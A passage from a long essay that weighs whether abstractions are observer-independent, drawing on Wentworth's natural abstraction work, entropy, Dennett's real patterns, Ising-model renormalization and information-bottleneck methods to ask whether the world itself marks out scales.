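In February 2026 a critic of the hypothesis argued that even the gas, Wentworth's best case, requires choices that physics doesn't determine. Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts the microstates compatible with a macrostate. In classical physics positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many microstates. Physicists therefore divide phase space, the space in which each point is one microstate, into cells and count the cells. The size of the cells is arbitrary, so the entropy has no unique value. The critic concluded that the macroscopic variables are not unique either, since different ways of dividing phase space give different macrostates.

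It's easy to check what changing the cell size does. Let Γ be the volume of phase space compatible with a macrostate of N particles, a the size of a cell for one particle, and k Boltzmann's constant. Then

S = k ln(Γ / aᴺ) = k ln Γ − kN ln a.

Doubling a lowers the entropy S by kN ln 2 for every macrostate with N particles. Temperature T and pressure P depend only on how the entropy changes with energy E and volume V:

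1/T = ∂S/∂E and P/T = ∂S/∂V.

Subtracting a constant from S changes neither of them. Energy, particle number and volume are defined without reference to cells. So the arbitrary cell size affects the entropy's zero point but not the predictive variables.

Someone could change which microstates are grouped together as well as the size of the cells. They could sort microstates only by whether one chosen particle is in the left half of the box, and this partition would have a well-defined entropy. But it would fail as a summary of the gas, because anyone who also knew the energy would make better predictions about the molecules' later speeds. People can draw any partition they like, but they can't decide whether it predicts well, and the critic's argument about cells doesn't show that they can.

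The critic has a better argument based on a different kind of entropy, which Josiah Willard Gibbs defined. It depends on the exact probability distribution over microstates, and under classical mechanics it never changes. Collisions in an isolated gas preserve information about its initial state but spread it into correlations among enormous numbers of particles, where no realistic observer can recover it. When Wentworth says that chaos wipes out information, he must therefore mean that chaos makes the information impossible to recover in practice, and what can be recovered depends partly on the observer.

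Spin echoes, which MRI scanners use, show that this can matter in practice. Atomic nuclei in slightly different magnetic fields rotate at slightly different rates, so they drift out of step and their combined signal fades. A radio pulse can reverse their relative positions, putting the faster nuclei behind, and the signal returns as they catch up. The initial alignment is therefore lost to someone who can measure only the combined signal, but still useful to someone who can also send the pulse. Doing the same with a gas would require reversing the motion of every molecule with extraordinary precision. The gas's predictive variables therefore hardly depend on the observer, even though the underlying information still exists.

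The critic also argues that theories at different scales don't join smoothly. Ray optics treats light as traveling in lines, and it should emerge from wave optics as the wavelength shrinks to zero. But where many rays crowd together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray optics predicts infinite brightness. At any nonzero wavelength, the brightness is finite and the lines have fine fringes that ray optics leaves out. The critic infers that each scale may have its own set of real things, with no single underlying description that all observers must approach.

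This doesn't contradict the nesting proof, which requires only that the larger-scale summary be some function of the smaller-scale one, even if that function is abrupt or very hard to compute. The fringes also don't depend on who is looking at the pool. But when the function is abrupt or hard to compute, nesting gives less reason to expect that an agent with good concepts at one scale could easily work out the concepts that suit the next.

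### What selects a summary

The nesting proof yields many valid summaries of the same mug and no reason to prefer one of them, so relativists can accept every step of it. A bare hand can use the warmth and texture of the glaze, but a hand in an oven glove can use very little of either. A potter who wants to copy the glaze needs its exact color, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to drink the coffee.

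Soto considered removing this dependence by averaging over observers and goals, so that a natural abstraction would be one that is a good summary for most of them. He saw that the average would be hard to define, and of little use if observers differed widely. By his own counting argument, an average that gives every possible goal equal weight also won't favor pressure over a scrambled partition of the same sizes, so someone has to decide which observers and goals count for more.

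*Abstractions are not Natural* includes a suggestion from the researcher Alex Altair to measure how much an agent's abstractions depend on its goals. Small changes to the goals might change the abstractions only slightly, and large changes to the abstractions might require exponentially different goals. The choice of observer would then matter much less in practice, but the essay's writer knew of no work that had tested this, and a test would need a measure of how similar two goals are.

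## The view that depending on scale is not depending on an observer

If a train moves at 30 meters per second and a passenger walks forward through it at 1.5, the passenger's speed is 1.5 meters per second relative to the train and 31.5 relative to the track. Neither figure is the passenger's one true speed, but once someone names a frame of reference (the body against which to measure motion), nobody's preferences can change the answer.

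Realists about summaries think that scale works in the same way. They accept that someone has to name a neighborhood before there is a definite summary, but they deny that the summary then depends on who named it. Information about the crack in a mug's handle doesn't reach the far wall, whether or not the person standing there cares about cracks. The question "What is the right summary of this mug?" therefore needs a distance to have a definite answer, just as "How fast is the passenger moving?" needs a reference frame.

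The comparison with velocity is limited because nested summaries convert in only one direction. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a velocity from either frame to the other, and neither frame contains more information. The summary at the handle contains everything in the summary at the wall, so the second can be derived from the first but not the other way around. Someone could argue from this that only the most detailed description is true and that coarser ones are just convenient. Realists therefore need a reason to count the coarser summaries as features of the world too.

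### Patterns that nobody has to notice

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) wanted to show that beliefs can be real without being separate structures in the brain. He began with a simpler case, six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars, and adds random noise, more in some frames than in others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern in the data as real if a shorter description of the data exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

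If the noise flips each dot with a probability of one percent, specifying which dots flipped takes about 73 bits on average, and describing the bars takes a few more. At 25 percent, the flipped dots take about 730 bits, so the saving is small. At 50 percent there is no saving and no pattern. These figures don't depend on anyone's eyesight. Dennett points out that if we wrote one of the noisier frames in hexadecimal digits, we would have great trouble telling it from a random string. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that were there all along but that we miss.

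Dennett also leaves part of the choice of pattern to the observer. He imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how much is lost through errors and how much work the calculation takes. Animals face the same trade-off. An insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Dennett thinks two patterns could even do equally well in the long run while giving different predictions in important cases. He thinks no deeper fact would then settle which is right, and the choice would be "up to the observer."

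Dennett rejected a comparison made by another philosopher, Donald Davidson, who had likened rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Dennett objected that two interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions about what the person will do, while switching between temperature scales never changes a prediction.

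Exact summaries at different distances fall between these two cases. We can't convert the wall's summary into the handle's, as we could with temperatures. But the two never disagree about anything that both of them predict. If s is a larger distance than r, then

P(Y_s | f_r(X)) = P(Y_s | f_s(X)),

because the extra detail in f_r makes no difference to anything beyond s. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, points to a related theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield. Roughly, it shows that the smallest set of states that predicts a process as well as possible is unique, apart from cases of probability zero. So if two people make different forecasts from the same data, at least one of them is leaving usable information aside.

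Practical summaries are always approximate, and sometimes they have to be. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* previews results for systems whose variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Unless some of the variables fix others exactly, a latent that meets the redundancy condition perfectly contains no information about the system. A useful latent therefore has to tolerate some error, and the amount tolerated controls how many dimensions it has. Dennett's ties can then return, so the realist has another reason to state a tolerance along with the distance.

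### What exists at each scale

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross extended Dennett's idea from beliefs to everything that science describes. Their definition of a real pattern, quoted in full in Ladyman and Lorenzetti's *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, has two conditions. First, the pattern must support predictions about new cases from at least one physically possible perspective. Second, it must encode information about something more efficiently than an item-by-item description would, and be indispensable, from some such perspective, for tracking some aspect of that thing. The perspective only has to be possible, so real patterns can exist where no observer has ever been.

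Ladyman and Ross concluded that what exists is relative to scale, in both space and time. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman defends this thesis with the example of interstellar gas. The gases that astronomers study are less dense than the best vacuum ever made in a laboratory, but over a large enough volume and time even such sparse atoms behave collectively. Whether a region contains a gas therefore depends on the scale at which one describes it. Ladyman also cites James Clerk Maxwell, who defined a material particle as a body so small that the distances between its parts don't matter "for the purposes of our investigation." By this definition a planet can be a particle. Ladyman denies that mentioning purposes concedes the relativists' point, because the world determines which descriptions work for a given purpose, and classical mechanics, for example, describes electrons poorly whatever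 the purpose.

This also answers the suggestion that only the most detailed description is true. According to Ladyman, some patterns can be found only at the right resolution, and anyone who doesn't recognize them has missed something about reality. He accepts that this makes some questions vague. For instance, the number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, though they all agree on the major ones.

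One criticism of such views is that they count too much as real. Ladyman and Lorenzetti discuss a version that Juha Saatsi directed at a related view, which holds that anything that helps a theory explain things is real as long as the theory succeeds within its range. Newton's gravitational force does this in his theory, but in general relativity gravity isn't a force, so accepting both accounts seems inconsistent. Ladyman and Lorenzetti answer that existence is relative to scale. The two accounts would then contradict each other only if we left out the scale, just as the passenger's two speeds would if we left out "relative to the train."

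The reply fits gravity less well than it fits the passenger. General relativity also covers the weak fields and slow motions for which Newton's theory works, so both theories describe gravity at that scale, and Newton's is an approximation there. Summaries of a mug avoid this difficulty, because the summary at the wall leaves out the crack in the handle but is consistent with it.

Elder-Vass (2025) makes a different criticism, that Ladyman and Ross apply conclusions from quantum mechanics to everything. He would rather divide the world into segments, such as the quantum and the material, and let different claims hold in each. The case for summaries of mugs and gases does not depend on quantum mechanics, so his criticism does not undermine it even if he is right.

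### Abstractions available and abstractions used

Wentworth thinks a mind's values affect which abstractions it uses, but not which ones are available in the world. He says an alien that watches Earth but doesn't care about anything on its surface will probably have no concept of a tree, and neither will an alien that has never observed Earth. People on an island near the equator may never use the concept of snow. He also makes the separate claim that the available abstractions form a discrete set.

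What is available can still change when the world does. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree remained, Wentworth says, much of its DNA sequence would no longer predict anything far away, so the sequence would stop being a natural abstraction. One of his readers suggested, and Wentworth agreed, that an unnatural category can become natural if enough influential agents use it, because others will then need it to predict what happens far away. For example, a national border may follow nothing in the landscape but still affect where roads, fences and soldiers go. The realist can accept this, just as we can accept that a driver's wishes affect how a car moves and still think its speed is a fact about that motion.

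Another reader objected that people in the same environment develop very different concepts for different tasks and tools. Traditional Pacific navigators picture a third island off to one side of their route and follow its position against the stars during the voyage. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes use an island that doesn't exist. The navigators had extreme difficulty understanding what a bird's-eye map represents. Both methods track how far the canoe has gone along its course, so someone who understood both could convert one into the other. The example supports Wentworth's distinction, but it also shows that having the same set of summaries available may help two people very little if they have learned to use different parts of it.

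An agent that can't store the whole summary is a harder case for the realist. One commenter observed that the best compression depends on someone's goals only when it has to lose information. Suppose the weather across a bay affects a village only through two independent facts, whether it will rain and whether it will be windy. With room for two bits, a farmer and a sailor should keep the same summary. With room for one, the farmer should keep the fact about rain and the sailor the fact about wind. The right summary can therefore differ between agents who share a system and a neighborhood, which is what a critic of conditional observer-independence needs to show.

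The realist could add the storage limit and how bad each kind of error is to the question, and physics would again determine the answer. But how bad an error is depends much more on an observer's values than a distance does. Wentworth's distinction therefore holds for summaries that keep everything relevant, but it weakens as agents have to discard more relevant information.

### A random network

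*Computing Natural Abstractions* (Wentworth, 2021) tests whether distant observers at a similar scale need the same information. Wentworth built an artificial world of 50,000 variables, laid out on a plane and joined into a mesh of triangles, so that most pairs are many steps apart, as most things are in physical space. Each variable is a weighted sum of the neighbors that feed into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. The weights are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/3.

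Wentworth then picked regions of about 110 variables each and computed the covariance matrix between two distant ones, with 109 and 129 variables. The number of nonzero singular values of this matrix is the number of dimensions the regions share, and so the size of the summary one region needs to keep for the other. At most seven could be nonzero, and he thought the true number was probably about three, because rounding errors could account for the rest. For the first region and a third one, he found at most eight shared dimensions, and again probably about three.

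The more important result was that the two summaries of the first region had nearly identical leading two dimensions, with correlations of about 0.996. Two of the three numbers worth knowing about the first region were therefore nearly the same from either of the other places. Other runs gave similar results, though the summary sometimes had two, four or five dimensions, and the number of matching dimensions varied.

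Wentworth also checked whether the method was just finding the variables on the edge of the region, which are always a sufficient summary. As he enlarged the region, the number of edge variables grew, but the summary stayed the same size. In this case, at least, noise and averaging make the summary much shorter than locality guarantees.

This is good evidence for the realist on one point. The second and third regions are like two observers in different parts of a room. Moving from one to the other changes the summary only a little, though it does change it, since the third dimension didn't clearly match. So the summary depends somewhat on the observer's position as well as their distance, just as the view of a mug depends on which side it is seen from.

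The experiment gives much less evidence about observers at different distances. It failed mainly when the program happened to pick two regions that were very close together or overlapping, as a hand and a handle are. Wentworth also tried replacing the mesh with randomly connected networks, in which any two variables are only a few steps apart. The summaries there had more like 10 or 12 dimensions, and whether they matched was "hit-and-miss." He had expected worse, but the change was in the direction that the close-range objection would predict.

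The network also provides no evidence about human concepts, because people have no words for parts of a random mesh to compare with its summaries. It has no counterpart to living things or machines, which hold some quantities steady by making many careful adjustments at once. Random weights would rarely produce such an arrangement. Wentworth also chose weights at the boundary between two simpler kinds of behavior. With lower weights, noise wipes out everything over a distance, and with higher ones, a single dimension dominates the system. He reasoned that a world that abstracts well at the boundary should do so everywhere, which is plausible for this family of networks but doesn't extend to chaotic systems such as a gas.

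### The charge of cheap objectivity

Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It has an exact location that nobody's opinion can change, but it is useless. Critics can say that the realist reading gives summaries no more objectivity than this. For example, we could sort the states of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is prime, and every state would have a definite classification. If a summary is objective only in the sense that the facts are settled once we fix how to group the states, then every concept is objective, and Soto's charge of circularity remains unanswered.

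Philosophers of science have met similar problems with patterns. McAllister asked how to tell which of the many patterns in a set of data are evidence of a real phenomenon. Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, considers critics who offer perverse patterns, such as every third car to pass an intersection, or the tip of one's nose together with a distant mountain. Her definition admits them, because it requires only that we can check for a pattern and sometimes get a definite yes or no. She argues that a definition of "pattern" shouldn't have to exclude bad ones, and that scientific practice excludes them through norms of coherence and cohesion. That is a reasonable defense of the definition, but it doesn't help a realist who wants physics to exclude bad summaries without relying on what investigators do.

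There are stricter tests. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can interpret the system as having it. Franklin and Robertson (2021), in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, require a kind to screen off the detail beneath it, so that the detail adds nothing to certain predictions, and to introduce something new. These requirements exclude objects such as the trout-turkey, the front half of a trout plus the back half of a turkey. The definition of a summary also requires screening off, and the prime-number partition fails that test because it leaves out the energy of the gas.

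But the strongest answer to the charge is that naming a distance gives much less information than naming a partition. A system with ten possible states has 115,975 partitions, so picking one takes about 17 bits. As the distance increases, the exact summaries can only merge groups, never split them, so at most ten different partitions can appear, and physics determines which ones. Naming a partition would already give the answer, but after naming a distance we still have to find out which partition goes with it. For the same reason, it isn't trivial that the passenger has a definite speed relative to the track, since naming the track doesn't tell us the speed.

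The choice of system can make having a definite summary somewhat trivial again, since even the tip of a nose and a mountain, taken together, have one at any distance. Natural latents handle this case fairly well. The two objects carry almost no information about each other, so they share no latent worth mentioning, and the summary of the pair is just their two separate summaries.

### Whether distance is privileged

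This answer requires that the family of summaries be ordered by something nobody chose. Distance seems to qualify, because a greater distance usually involves more noisy steps. No comparable fact connects partitions by prime numbers to physics.

The distance that matters, though, is the number of causal steps rather than the number of meters. Two people on a telephone call can hear fine details of each other's voices across an ocean, while a neighbor on the other side of a thick wall hears nothing. The same effect appears in Wentworth's randomly connected networks, where a few direct links bring everything close together. A realist can measure distance in causal steps without making it a matter of opinion. But then no one could say what counts as far away without first knowing how the world is connected.

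The shape of the neighborhood raises another difficulty. Spheres around a mug form a single series, each inside the next. But two long boxes pointing in different directions don't fit inside each other, and neither box's summary has to determine the other's. A room divided into 100 cells contains about 10³⁰ possible regions. Someone free to choose among all of them could tailor a region to suit a favored concept, which is much harder to do when the only choice is a distance. The realist's answer is therefore strongest for boundaries with short descriptions.

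Even simple boundaries give more than one ordering by scale. Ladyman lists several kinds of scale, including length, time, the number of parts and the number of interactions, and denies that they form a single hierarchy. For example, higher energy goes with shorter lengths in particle physics, but not in the physics of gravity.

How far an effect spreads doesn't determine how long it lasts. When someone sets the mug down on a table, the clink reaches the far wall in a few hundredths of a second and fades before the next day, while the crack lasts but never reaches the wall. A summary for the whole room over the next second therefore includes the clink and omits the crack, and a summary for the handle tomorrow does the reverse. We can't compute either summary from the other. A complete question about the mug has to specify a duration as well as a distance, and physics provides no conversion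 between the two that would put all the summaries in a single order.

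## Whether the world itself marks out scales

Suppose the summary of a mug were the same for every boundary between one millimeter and ten centimeters away, and changed only outside that range. Someone who chose a boundary at one centimeter would get the same summary as someone who chose five, so neither would need to justify the choice. This kind of gap between the distances or times over which different features persist is called a scale separation.

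Relativists and realists agree that a summary needs a scale, but wide gaps between the distances at which features fade would support realism over relativism. With such gaps, a rough choice of scale is enough, and it matters little who makes it. If features instead fade evenly across all distances, each choice gives a slightly different summary, and people can choose among them only according to their interests.

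### Whether concepts form a discrete set

Wentworth believes that the natural abstractions in our world form an approximately discrete set. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but it won't have a concept that differs from "tree" by an arbitrarily small amount. People can make finer distinctions, such as between kinds of snow, but he expects each finer concept to be unambiguous too.

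His main evidence is that people learn words from a handful of examples. Ten yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate meanings, while the number of ways to group the states of a mole of atoms is far larger. Learners must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings, and Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about babies. This is better evidence about people than about the world, though, because the short list could come from similarities between learners' brains rather than from physics.

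One reader doubted that the set is discrete and compared concepts to the colors in a limited palette. A small picture of a dog that has to be sent using only 100 colors has a best palette. The reader asked whether concepts shouldn't likewise shift continuously with small changes in a mind's values, senses or training.

Wentworth replied with a picture of points that fall into six clusters, in two rows of three. Different clustering algorithms will draw slightly different edges around the clusters, but they will find six clusters, two (the rows), three (the columns), or perhaps just one. He wouldn't expect a continuous series of answers between six and one.

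Suppose that in this example neighboring points within a cluster are at most 1 cm apart, the gaps between clusters within each row are 5 cm, and the gap between the rows is 50 cm. If we join all points closer than some threshold, any threshold between 1 and 5 cm gives six clusters, and any threshold between 5 and 50 cm gives two. The exact threshold hardly matters because of the gaps. If the points filled the page evenly, neither six nor two would stand out. Even with the gaps, the rows and columns don't nest, so a discrete set of concepts need not form a single series from fine to coarse.

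Erik and colleagues describe how a continuum could arise for a rotating gear. One mind might track its speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of concepts, each keeping slightly different information. Any small patch of the gear is enough to estimate both the speed and the temperature, and therefore every weighted sum of them, so redundancy doesn't rule out the mixtures. Erik and colleagues take the discreteness claim to be that minds generally don't use these mixtures, apart from some small ambiguity where different values or environments favor slightly different concepts.

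Distance can supply a reason to avoid the mixtures, as long as the features in them fade at different rates.

### Three features that fade at different distances

Let a system have three independent features, each of which follows a bell curve. Let ρ be the correlation between a feature and its copy at distance d, and suppose that

ρ = exp(−d/L),

where L is 0.1 mm for one feature, 10 mm for another and 1,000 mm for the last. The copy then gives −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information about the original. The table shows how many bits survive, with zero standing for less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

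| Distance | L = 0.1 mm | L = 10 mm | L = 1,000 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | 1.23 | 4.48 | 7.80 |
| 0.1 mm | 0.10 | 2.83 | 6.14 |
| 1 mm | 0 | 1.23 | 4.48 |
| 10 mm | 0 | 0.10 | 2.83 |
| 100 mm | 0 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 mm | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The number of bits keeps falling as distance grows. Even a feature that persists to much larger distances loses about half a bit each time the distance doubles. But the list of features worth keeping stays the same over wide ranges of distance. If we drop any feature that carries less than 0.1 bits, the summary has two features from about 0.1 mm to 10 mm, and one from there to about a meter.

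These plateaus also make the choice of tolerance less important. A feature drops out at a distance of 0.14 times its L if we require a full bit, and at 2.1 times its L if we require only a hundredth of a bit. Every tolerance between these two leaves the same two features at any distance from 0.22 to 1.4 mm, and the same single feature from 22 to 140 mm. This works because neighboring values of L differ by a factor of 100. If they differed by a factor of less than about 15, no distance would give the same features for all these tolerances.

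The gap in L is also a reason not to mix features. Someone at 100 mm who can keep only one number should keep the feature with the longest L, which gives 1.23 bits about its distant copy. An equal mixture of that feature and the 10 mm one gives only 0.38 bits about the distant copies of both features together. If both features had the same L, every mixture would do equally well, and distance would give no reason to prefer speed or temperature to any weighted sum of them.

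Suppose we replace the three features with 41, whose lengths run from 0.1 to 1,000 mm with ten for every factor of ten. At 1 mm, 31 of them carry at least 0.1 bits, 22 carry at least a full bit, and 34 carry at least a hundredth of a bit. At 2 mm, the number carrying at least 0.1 bits falls to 28. The plateaus disappear because, anywhere between 0.1 mm and a meter, increasing the distance by a little over a quarter removes at least one feature.

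In the limit of a continuous spread, the lengths can disappear from the formula altogether. If we add up the exponentials for all values of L and give each a weight proportional to 1/Lᵃ⁺¹, with a greater than zero, the total is

∫ exp(−d/L) L⁻ᵃ⁻¹ dL = Γ(a) d⁻ᵃ,

where the gamma function Γ(a) is just a constant. The correlation falls as a power of distance. Doubling the distance always divides it by 2ᵃ, whether from one millimeter to two or from one meter to two, so no distance is special.

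### A magnet at and away from its critical temperature

Both patterns occur in the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. In its two-dimensional version, each site of a square grid holds a spin that points up or down, and neighboring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. Heat disrupts this alignment, so most spins point the same way only below a critical temperature. Above it, up and down spins are about equally common.

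Well above the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls off roughly exponentially over a distance called the correlation length. In the model's exact solution, this length along a row is about 0.9 grid spacings at twice the critical temperature, 6 spacings at 10 percent above it and 57 spacings at 1 percent above it. Anyone several correlation lengths away can ignore the individual spins. Below the critical temperature, deviations from the majority also fade over a finite length, but the majority direction persists across the whole grid. The summary at distances well beyond the correlation length is therefore almost entirely the majority direction.

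At the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite. Patches of agreeing spins come in every size and contain smaller patches of opposite spins. The correlation between two spins falls as the distance to the power −1/4, so doubling the distance multiplies the correlation by 0.84, however far apart the spins already are. The only characteristic lengths left are the grid spacing and the size of the whole system.

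Reaching a critical point takes precise tuning. A correlation length of a million spacings, for example, requires a temperature within a millionth of the critical value. But this doesn't show that gaps are the normal case, because some systems have a wide range of scales without anyone tuning them. In a turbulent river, large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity stops them, so the water contains eddies of every size in between.

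### Finding a summary from the environment

Physicists use renormalization to study how a system's description changes with scale. They repeatedly replace groups of variables with fewer variables and work out how the new ones interact. This requires choosing the new variables. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a way to find them from data alone, using almost the same criterion as Wentworth's definition of a summary.

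Their method divides the system into a small block, a buffer around the block and an environment beyond the buffer. It then searches for a few new variables, computed from the block, that share as much information as possible with the environment. The input is a large set of sample configurations, with no description of the forces. Two neural networks learn the probabilities of the block on its own and of the block together with the environment, and a third adjusts the new variables to increase the shared information.

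For a two-by-two block of the Ising model and a single new variable, the network gave all four spins equal weight, so the variable follows the block's majority. Physicists had reached the same choice by intuition decades earlier. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied the method repeatedly to grids of 128 by 128 spins, halving the width each time. Grids that started below the critical temperature looked colder with each step, and those that started above it looked hotter. They could locate the critical temperature to within 1 percent from the point where the two diverged. At that temperature, each step produces a grid that is statistically like the last, so the same kind of summary suits every scale.

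A harder test used a model in which rods cover a grid so that each site touches exactly one rod end. The variables that matter at a distance in this model are certain averages of the rods' arrangement, which behave like an electric field. The network found these averages without being given the underlying mathematics. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of tightly linked spins that had no connection with the rods or with other pairs. The pairs formed a conspicuous regular pattern, but the network gave them no weight. A standard network trained to reproduce the data picked out variables other than those that matter at a distance. These results are good evidence that a pattern can be regular and easy to notice without belonging in a distant observer's summary.

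However, Koch-Janusz and Ringel set the width of the buffer by hand instead of having the network find it, and they usually make it comparable to the width of the block. Without a buffer, the method would also preserve correlations between the block and its immediate surroundings, which are short-range detail. So the width determines which correlations count as short-range, as the boundary of a neighborhood does. In the example with three features, any buffer from about 0.22 to 1.4 mm would lead to the same two features. Varying the width and looking for ranges over which the new variables stay the same would turn the method into a test for gaps.

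*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) shows that a poor choice of new variables complicates the description of a physical system. If we keep every other spin of a two-dimensional Ising grid and drop the rest, the remaining spins interact in much more complicated ways than before. But if each block's new variables keep all the information the block had about its environment, short-range interactions between blocks stay short-range. Such variables may not exist if their number and type are fixed in advance. For a one-dimensional Ising chain, though, the complicated interactions shrink steadily as the variables retain more of that information. This counts against the idea that every partition is as good as any other, whatever an observer wants to predict.

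### Discrete features without a special distance

A related method puts a price on storage. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, use the information bottleneck, which compresses data V into a summary H while keeping information about some chosen variable E. It does this by minimizing

I(V; H) − β I(H; E),

where I is shared information and β is the number of stored bits that one bit about E is worth. When β is low, the best summary is empty. As β rises, features enter the summary one at a time, each at a definite threshold.

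For independent bell-curve features, a feature with correlation ρ enters when β reaches 1/ρ². At 1 mm, the three features in the table enter when β is about 1.002, 1.22 and 485,000,000. An agent that would store a million bits to gain one would therefore track the same two features as an agent that would store only two, but more precisely. With the 41 closely spaced features, those whose L is close to 1 mm enter at 4.9, 7.4 and 12.4, so agents with fairly similar values of β could track different features.

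Someone still has to choose E. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) contrasts this with most forms of renormalization, which require an ordering of the features in advance. Gordon and colleagues likewise accept that relevance makes sense only relative to a task. But they proved that when E is everything beyond a wide buffer, the first feature to enter is the one that physicists, for reasons unrelated to compression, already considered most important at long range. In a simulation of the Ising model on a narrow cylinder at its critical temperature, that feature was the magnetization, the average direction of the spins, and it entered almost exactly at the predicted threshold.

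At the critical temperature, the features still have a definite order of importance, although no distance between the grid spacing and the size of the system is special. Correlations of the magnetization fall as distance to the power −1/4, while those of the local energy, the next most important feature, fall as distance to the power −2. Ignoring constant factors, the magnetization correlation is 0.56 at ten grid spacings and 0.32 at a hundred, while the energy correlation is 0.01 and 0.0001. A distant observer who can keep only one number about a block should keep its magnetization at any of these distances.

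Even if concepts are discrete, as Wentworth claims, the range of scales can be continuous. Two observers may then agree that they should track magnetization but have no shared reason to average it over blocks of ten spins instead of eleven.

### Gaps in time

Gaps between durations work in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that after T steps the state splits into a part that has almost certainly stayed the same and a part that no longer depends on where it started. They argue that the unchanged part should then be an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state at step T. Either state alone is enough to estimate it, and once we know it, the two states are nearly independent.

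For example, suppose a fly lives in two rooms, each with a left half and a right half, joined by a keyhole. Every second, it changes halves with probability one in ten and, independently, changes rooms with probability one in a million. After one second, knowing which half it started in still gives 0.53 bits of information about which half it is in now. After 20 seconds, it gives less than 0.0001 bits. But even after 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, knowing which room it started in gives 0.92 bits about which room it is in now.

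For any interval from 20 seconds to nearly three hours, the fly's room is an approximate natural latent, and it isn't worth recording which half of the room the fly is in. Someone asking about the next minute should therefore use the same summary as someone asking about the next hour. Knowing the room isn't enough to predict where the fly will be in one second, and after a month it gives almost no information about where the fly is.

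If the house had many rooms, with openings of every size between them, the fly's position would stop depending on which room it started in after a minute for some rooms, an hour for others and a day for others. Each interval would then need a slightly different grouping of rooms. Two exact natural latents over the same parts must determine each other, so the continuum of latents would come from varying the interval, not from rival latents at any one interval.

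### Levels as peaks of regularity

The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested in 1976 that the levels scientists talk about, such as atoms, cells and organisms, are sizes at which things behave especially regularly. He drew graphs of three possible worlds, plotting the regularity and predictability of objects against their size. One graph has sharp, equal peaks at certain sizes. Another has no sharp peaks, and Wimsatt thought scientists in such a world might wonder whether they had chosen the right variables. The third, which he proposed for our own world, has a high peak at single atoms, followed by peaks that get lower and broader as size increases.

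If Wimsatt is right, our world has clear gaps among small things and increasingly blurred ones among large things. Nobody has tested this. One reason to expect peaks is that different forces matter most at different sizes, with chemical bonds holding molecules together and gravity moving planets. But gravity also holds individual molecules in the atmosphere, and things of very different sizes can interact, as when a five-millimeter louse lives on a thirteen-meter whale. Still, the louse responds to the patch of skin under its feet, not to the whole whale, so the information that passes between them may belong to one small scale.

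Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, propose a way to measure such peaks in small systems whose transition probabilities are fully known. They score each partition of the states by how certain its next state is, given its present one, and by the extent to which different present states lead to different next ones. A partition adds to the system's causal workings only if it scores higher than every finer partition below it. In one five-state system, only five of the 52 partitions met this condition. In a six-state system, the full description scored 0.63, an arbitrary grouping scored 0.13 and a well-chosen grouping into pairs scored 0.84.

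For the fly, the full description scores 0.77, the description by halves scores 0.53 and the description by rooms scores almost exactly 1. The rooms therefore score highest without anyone having to say what they want to predict. Jansma and Hoel conclude that some levels are privileged, but they don't claim that a single level is best. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which introduced the version of the theory they extend, treats a system as best described by all the scales that contribute.

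A partition scores well if it predicts its own next state, but a summary doesn't have to do that. At one second, the rooms score highest even though they omit which half the fly is in, and that still makes a good deal of difference to where it will be. The score also gives equal weight to every state at each scale, which is a reasonable convention, but a critic could say it reintroduces a choice.

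### Levels that need nothing from below

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a different test, based on how software relates to hardware. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of electrons in the transistors. The paper looks for natural systems with levels that are self-contained in the same way.

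Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarser one that we compute from it. Z has informational closure if X's past predicts Z's future no better than Z's past does. It has causal closure if someone can control Z at its own level without knowing the details in X. Computational closure compares a machine that keeps only the distinctions in Z's past that affect Z's future with a machine that does the same for X. Z is computationally closed if we can get its machine by merging states of X's machine. Rosas and colleagues find that the computationally closed levels form a lattice, a set ordered from fine to coarse in which some levels may be neither finer nor coarser than others. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject, reports that informational and causal closure, as Rosas and colleagues define them, are equivalent to each other and stricter than computational closure.

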